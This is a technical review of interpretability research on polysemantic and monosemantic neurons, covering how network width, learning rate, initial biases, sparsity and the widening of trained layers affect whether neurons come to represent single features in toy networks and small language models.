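Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) varied the width of their networks in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. The networks' main task was to recover 512 features, about 8 of them present at a time, from a random compression into 64 numbers. The researchers presented the features one at a time and counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature supplied more than 99.9% of its total activation.

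Adding neurons lowered the loss until there were about as many neurons as features. Beyond that point the loss barely improved, but the number of monosemantic neurons kept growing. In the largest networks, that number was still growing late in training, after the loss had levelled off. However, the share of neurons that were monosemantic peaked at one neuron per feature. Jermyn and colleagues suspect the share would have risen further in the largest networks with more training.

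The learning rate also made a large difference at a fixed width. Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss at different learning rates, but those trained at low rates had many polysemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and another 5 had two.

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which probably filter out interference. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all biases near −1 and let them decay slowly towards zero during the first half of training. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested. When there were more neurons than features, these networks also had a lower loss than networks whose biases started near zero. On an absolute-value task, the more monosemantic networks also had a lower loss, but the negative starting bias worked reliably only with slower decay or a high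 learning rate.

Even the cleanest networks kept about as many polysemantic neurons as the input had dimensions (65 for 64 dimensions and 33 for 32). Together, these neurons mainly computed a linear correction that adjusted the network's confidence in its answer.

The inputs also limited how many neurons were monosemantic. With more features present at once, the layer's 64 inputs no longer carried enough information to recover them exactly. When about 128 were present, almost no monosemantic neurons remained.

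### Mixed neurons in a layer with enough room

A layer can have enough neurons for its features and still mix them. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) gives an example using networks that classify points in a plane by quadrant. A hand-built network with four first-layer neurons, one for each sign of each coordinate, makes no errors on the test points. A trained network of the same size reached 99.7% accuracy, but two of its four first-layer neurons mixed both coordinates. A network trained with three first-layer neurons had two that depended mainly on one coordinate and one that mixed them, so the larger network had no more single-coordinate neurons than the smaller one. These are single small networks, and Bleher points out that whether a neuron counts as mixed depends on the choice of features. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees could reverse which neurons count as mixed.

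In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) explain how such mixing can arise by chance. They call this incidental polysemanticity, and their online report *Incidental polysemanticity* describes the mechanism in detail. Their network encodes each feature in a hidden layer and reconstructs it using the same weights. The outputs have a ReLU but the hidden neurons do not, so hidden activations can be negative. Training presents one feature at a time and penalises the total size of the hidden activations.

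At the start, random weights connect each feature slightly to every neuron. Training to reconstruct the feature makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all the weights by the same amount. Leaving out constants, a weight w grows only if

|w| > λ/(1 − s)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and s is the sum of the squares of the feature's weights. As the reconstruction improves, s approaches 1 and the threshold rises, which removes the smaller weights until only one is left. The neuron that starts with the strongest connection to a feature usually ends up representing it.

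If one neuron happens to start with the strongest connection to both cats and cars, it may end up representing both. This causes no error if the two weights have opposite signs, such as 1 for cats and −1 for cars. A car input then adds −1 to the cat output, which the ReLU turns into zero. If the signs are the same, the concepts interfere, and training weakens one or both connections until the neuron no longer represents both.

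With n features and m neurons, two given features have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, and half of the pairs that share a neuron have opposite signs, so we expect about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. For 100 features, this means about 25 in a layer of 100 neurons, 2 or 3 in a layer of 1,000, and one in a layer of 2,500. Experiments with the toy network agreed well with the formula. Widening reduces this kind of mixing, but a layer may need far more neurons than features to avoid it.

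A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on features never appearing together. In the example above, a cat and a car together give the neuron an activation of 1 − 1 = 0, so both outputs fail. Training on inputs that sometimes contain both would therefore favor separating them. The reply was that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but neither side had measured how often they would have to do so for the network to separate them.

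It is also hard to tell whether a real layer mixes features by chance or because it has too few neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that polysemantic responses alone don't show which is the case. One would have to show that the layer represents more recoverable features than it has neurons.

*Incidental polysemanticity* proposes a remedy but does not test it. The remedy is almost the same as applying Net2WiderNet with noisy copies to a single polysemantic neuron, in the hope that each copy will take over one feature after a few more training steps.

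The toy network uses the same weights in both directions, so two exact copies that preserve the function each have weights of 0.71 for cats and −0.71 for cars. The weights for cats then add up to 1.41 instead of 1, which increases the penalty. Training would therefore probably concentrate cats on the copy with the larger weight after the noise is added. It would do the same for cars independently, because the ReLU removes any interference between the two concepts. If the noise is random, both concepts would end up on the same copy half of the time. With ten copies, this would happen only 10% of the time, so the remedy could work here, but it would require many neurons.

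### When neurons specialise without help

Chance can also help neurons specialise. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on inputs from separate clusters. The correct answer depends on a different input direction in each cluster. The networks received no cluster labels, so they had to learn both which cluster an input belonged to and which direction mattered there.

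They call a neuron specialised if its weights lie almost entirely along the directions that matter for one cluster (a cosine of at least 0.9). A specialised neuron may still be active for other clusters, so they also calculated how much of its squared activation came from its own cluster. The table leaves out neurons that contribute almost nothing to the output. GELU is a smooth version of ReLU, while ReGLU and SwiGLU multiply two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate.

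| Nonlinearity | Specialised, 25 clusters | Of these, over half of activation from own cluster | Specialised, 50 clusters | Of these, over half of activation from own cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 15.7% | 65.7% | 22.2% | 99.5% |
| GELU | 77.7% | 45.7% | 74.6% | 65.4% |
| ReGLU | 44.3% | 95.6% | 75.3% | 99.2% |
| SwiGLU | 57.7% | 71.8% | 39.9% | 68.9% |

Randomly oriented weights would produce almost no specialised neurons, so training clearly creates them. But in the ReLU network with 25 clusters, only about 10% of the neurons that mattered met both criteria. The second criterion is lenient, because a neuron passes with 51% of its activation from one cluster and 49% from another. The table doesn't show the effect of width, because every network had 4,096 neurons, or the effect of adding clusters, because the two experiments used different data.

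A theorem in the paper does involve width. In a simplified version of the task, Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that if the weights start small enough, every neuron's weights turn towards the directions of a single cluster early in training. The neuron's random starting direction alone determines which cluster it is, and all K clusters are equally likely. A network of width m then has at least one neuron for every cluster, except with probability η, if

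m ≥ K ln(K/η)

With 1,000 clusters, about 9,900 neurons are enough to keep the risk of missing one to 5%. With 1,000 features, the network of Lecomte and colleagues would need 250,000 neurons to bring the expected number of polysemantic neurons down to one. The numbers differ because each neuron here comes to represent one cluster, so extra neurons are needed only to avoid missing a cluster. In the other network, each feature ends up on one neuron, and two features can easily end up on the same one.

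The theorem is about the direction of the weights, so it doesn't guarantee that a neuron is active only for its own cluster. It also assumes unlimited data and the same cubic function in every cluster.

### Width and sparsity in a language model

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) give the clearest comparison of width with sparse activity. They trained five-layer language models on short children's stories and varied the number of neurons per layer. In some models, they kept only the activations of the few most active neurons in each layer for each token and set the rest to zero.

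Each figure in the table is the average AutoInterp score of 100 neurons. AutoInterp tests how well an automatic description of a neuron predicts its activity. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, 8 neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Making the dense model 32 times wider raised the score by about 0.10, and restricting the widest model to 8 active neurons raised it by another 0.20. Korznikov and colleagues therefore attribute the sparse model's advantage to sparsity. But width still helps indirectly, because it makes up for the accuracy lost to sparsity. The sparse model needs eight times as many neurons to predict text about as well as the dense model with 1,024. From a formula fitted to 35 models, the researchers estimate that a model must be about 2.3 times as wide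 to keep the same loss when its active neurons are reduced from 64 to 8.

To examine how clean neurons become mixed, they then trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the output of the sparse model's middle layer, which has 8,192. The dense layer's normalised error was 0.078, so it reproduced about 92% of the variation. To match neurons between the two layers, they calculated each dense neuron's average activation when a given sparse neuron was active, and each sparse neuron's average activation when a given dense neuron was active.

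For each sparse neuron, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of this activation. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the total for one dense neuron. Dense neuron 310, for example, combines four unrelated sparse neurons. One is active on "own" and promotes words for body parts, and another is active on "upon" and promotes expressions of time. The other two are active on "they" and "together".

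A dense neuron's weights also resemble a weighted average of the weights of the sparse neurons it represents. The average cosine similarity was 0.60, compared with 0.15 when the neurons were matched at random. This suggests that the mixture has a structure that methods for dividing a neuron's weights could recover.

The figure of 150 probably overstates the mixing somewhat. Eight sparse neurons are active on each token, so some may be linked to a dense neuron only because they are often active alongside the ones that drive it. The same problem affects the finding that sparse neurons which are often active together tend to share dense neurons. Two neurons that are active on the same tokens will have similar averages whether or not the dense layer combines them.

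Even so, undoing the compression one neuron at a time would be hard. Splitting each dense neuron into eight would restore the original width, but each copy would still represent about 19 sparse neurons on average. For each copy to represent only one sparse neuron, each dense neuron would need about 150 copies, or roughly 154,000 in all. Each of the 8,192 original sparse neurons would then be represented by about 19 copies, a kind of duplication that DUNE can also produce.

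Korznikov and colleagues knew the clean solution because they had trained the sparse layer first. They note that their small models mainly learn simple patterns of grammar and storytelling, so larger models may mix concepts differently.

### Rewriting a trained layer with more neurons

The online report *Sparse MLP Distillation* instead starts from an ordinary trained layer and looks for a wider, cleaner version, which makes it the closest of these studies to splitting neurons in an existing network. The original layer comes from a two-layer language model trained on children's stories and has 4,096 neurons. The new layer has four times as many and is trained to reproduce the original's outputs, with a penalty on its activations to keep them sparse.

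About 29% of the new neurons each imitated a single original neuron. The new layer was four times as wide as the original, so this was roughly one imitation per original neuron. The rest were active much less often and were easier to understand. The researcher rated the first 50 neurons of the new layer by hand from 0 to 4, and did the same for a sparse autoencoder of equal size.

| Neurons | Interpretability score |
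|---|---|
| New layer, imitations | 1.154 |
| New layer, other neurons | 2.833 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 3.176 |

The imitations were no easier to understand than the original neurons, and they accounted for most of the reproduced output. The new layer also had a higher error than the autoencoder, 3.30 compared with 1.08, and a stronger penalty raised it further. The new layer therefore failed to combine accuracy with single-concept neurons, though its task was harder than the autoencoder's. The autoencoder receives the activations it has to reconstruct, while the new layer has to compute its output from the original layer's inputs.

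The results were more discouraging for widening when the new layer used GELU, as the original does. Even with four times the width and a penalty that favoured sparse activity, about 70% of the new neurons became imitations of the polysemantic ones, typically in nearly identical pairs or triplets, and the rest were nearly inactive.

A commenter on *Sparse MLP Distillation* had more success with a stronger penalty in a four-layer ReLU model. The imitations almost disappeared, and nearly all the remaining active neurons seemed interpretable. Replacing one layer with a sparse version preserved between 81% and 96% of that layer's contribution to the model's predictions. The commenter concluded that the method needed a stronger penalty and was still worth pursuing. So a wide, fairly clean approximation of a trained layer can exist, but this one still changed the function.

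### Can training get there from copies?

In other experiments by Elhage and colleagues, gradient descent had trouble moving between arrangements of features and often stopped at one that wasn't the best. For one set of toy models, they trained 1,000 networks for each setting and showed the one with the lowest loss. That is possible when training starts from random weights, but a widened network has to start from the arrangement it inherits.

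Jermyn and colleagues found monosemantic and polysemantic solutions with equal loss and weakly believe that no path of equal loss connects them. They argue that if such a path existed, the number of monosemantic neurons should have changed more after the loss levelled off. But the number did keep rising in their largest networks, so this argument isn't conclusive. Even if such a path exists, the loss is the same all along it, so minimizing the loss wouldn't move a network from one solution to the other.

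Copies also inherit the original neuron's bias. In the networks Jermyn and colleagues studied, polysemantic neurons had slightly positive biases and monosemantic ones had moderately negative biases, so the bias of a copied polysemantic neuron would start with the wrong sign for a monosemantic one. Lowering the bias after copying would change the network's function. For example, if we lowered the cat-and-car neuron's bias from −1 to −2, it would no longer respond to a cat or a car alone.

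The theorem of Abedsoltan and colleagues also depends on random starting directions. Exact copies all point the same way, so under the theorem's conditions they would turn towards the same cluster. Noise could still separate them if the original were balanced between two clusters, because the proof shows that such mixed directions are unstable. But the proof covers the start of training, when the weights are tiny and almost all of the error remains. In a trained network most of the error is gone, so training would probably push the copies apart much more weakly.

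The toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues would suit a direct test because their features are known. One could train a network with 256 neurons, widen it to 1,024 with noisy copies of its neurons and continue training, then compare it with a network that had 1,024 neurons from the start. If the widened network had far fewer monosemantic neurons at the same loss, its starting point rather than its width would be limiting monosemanticity.
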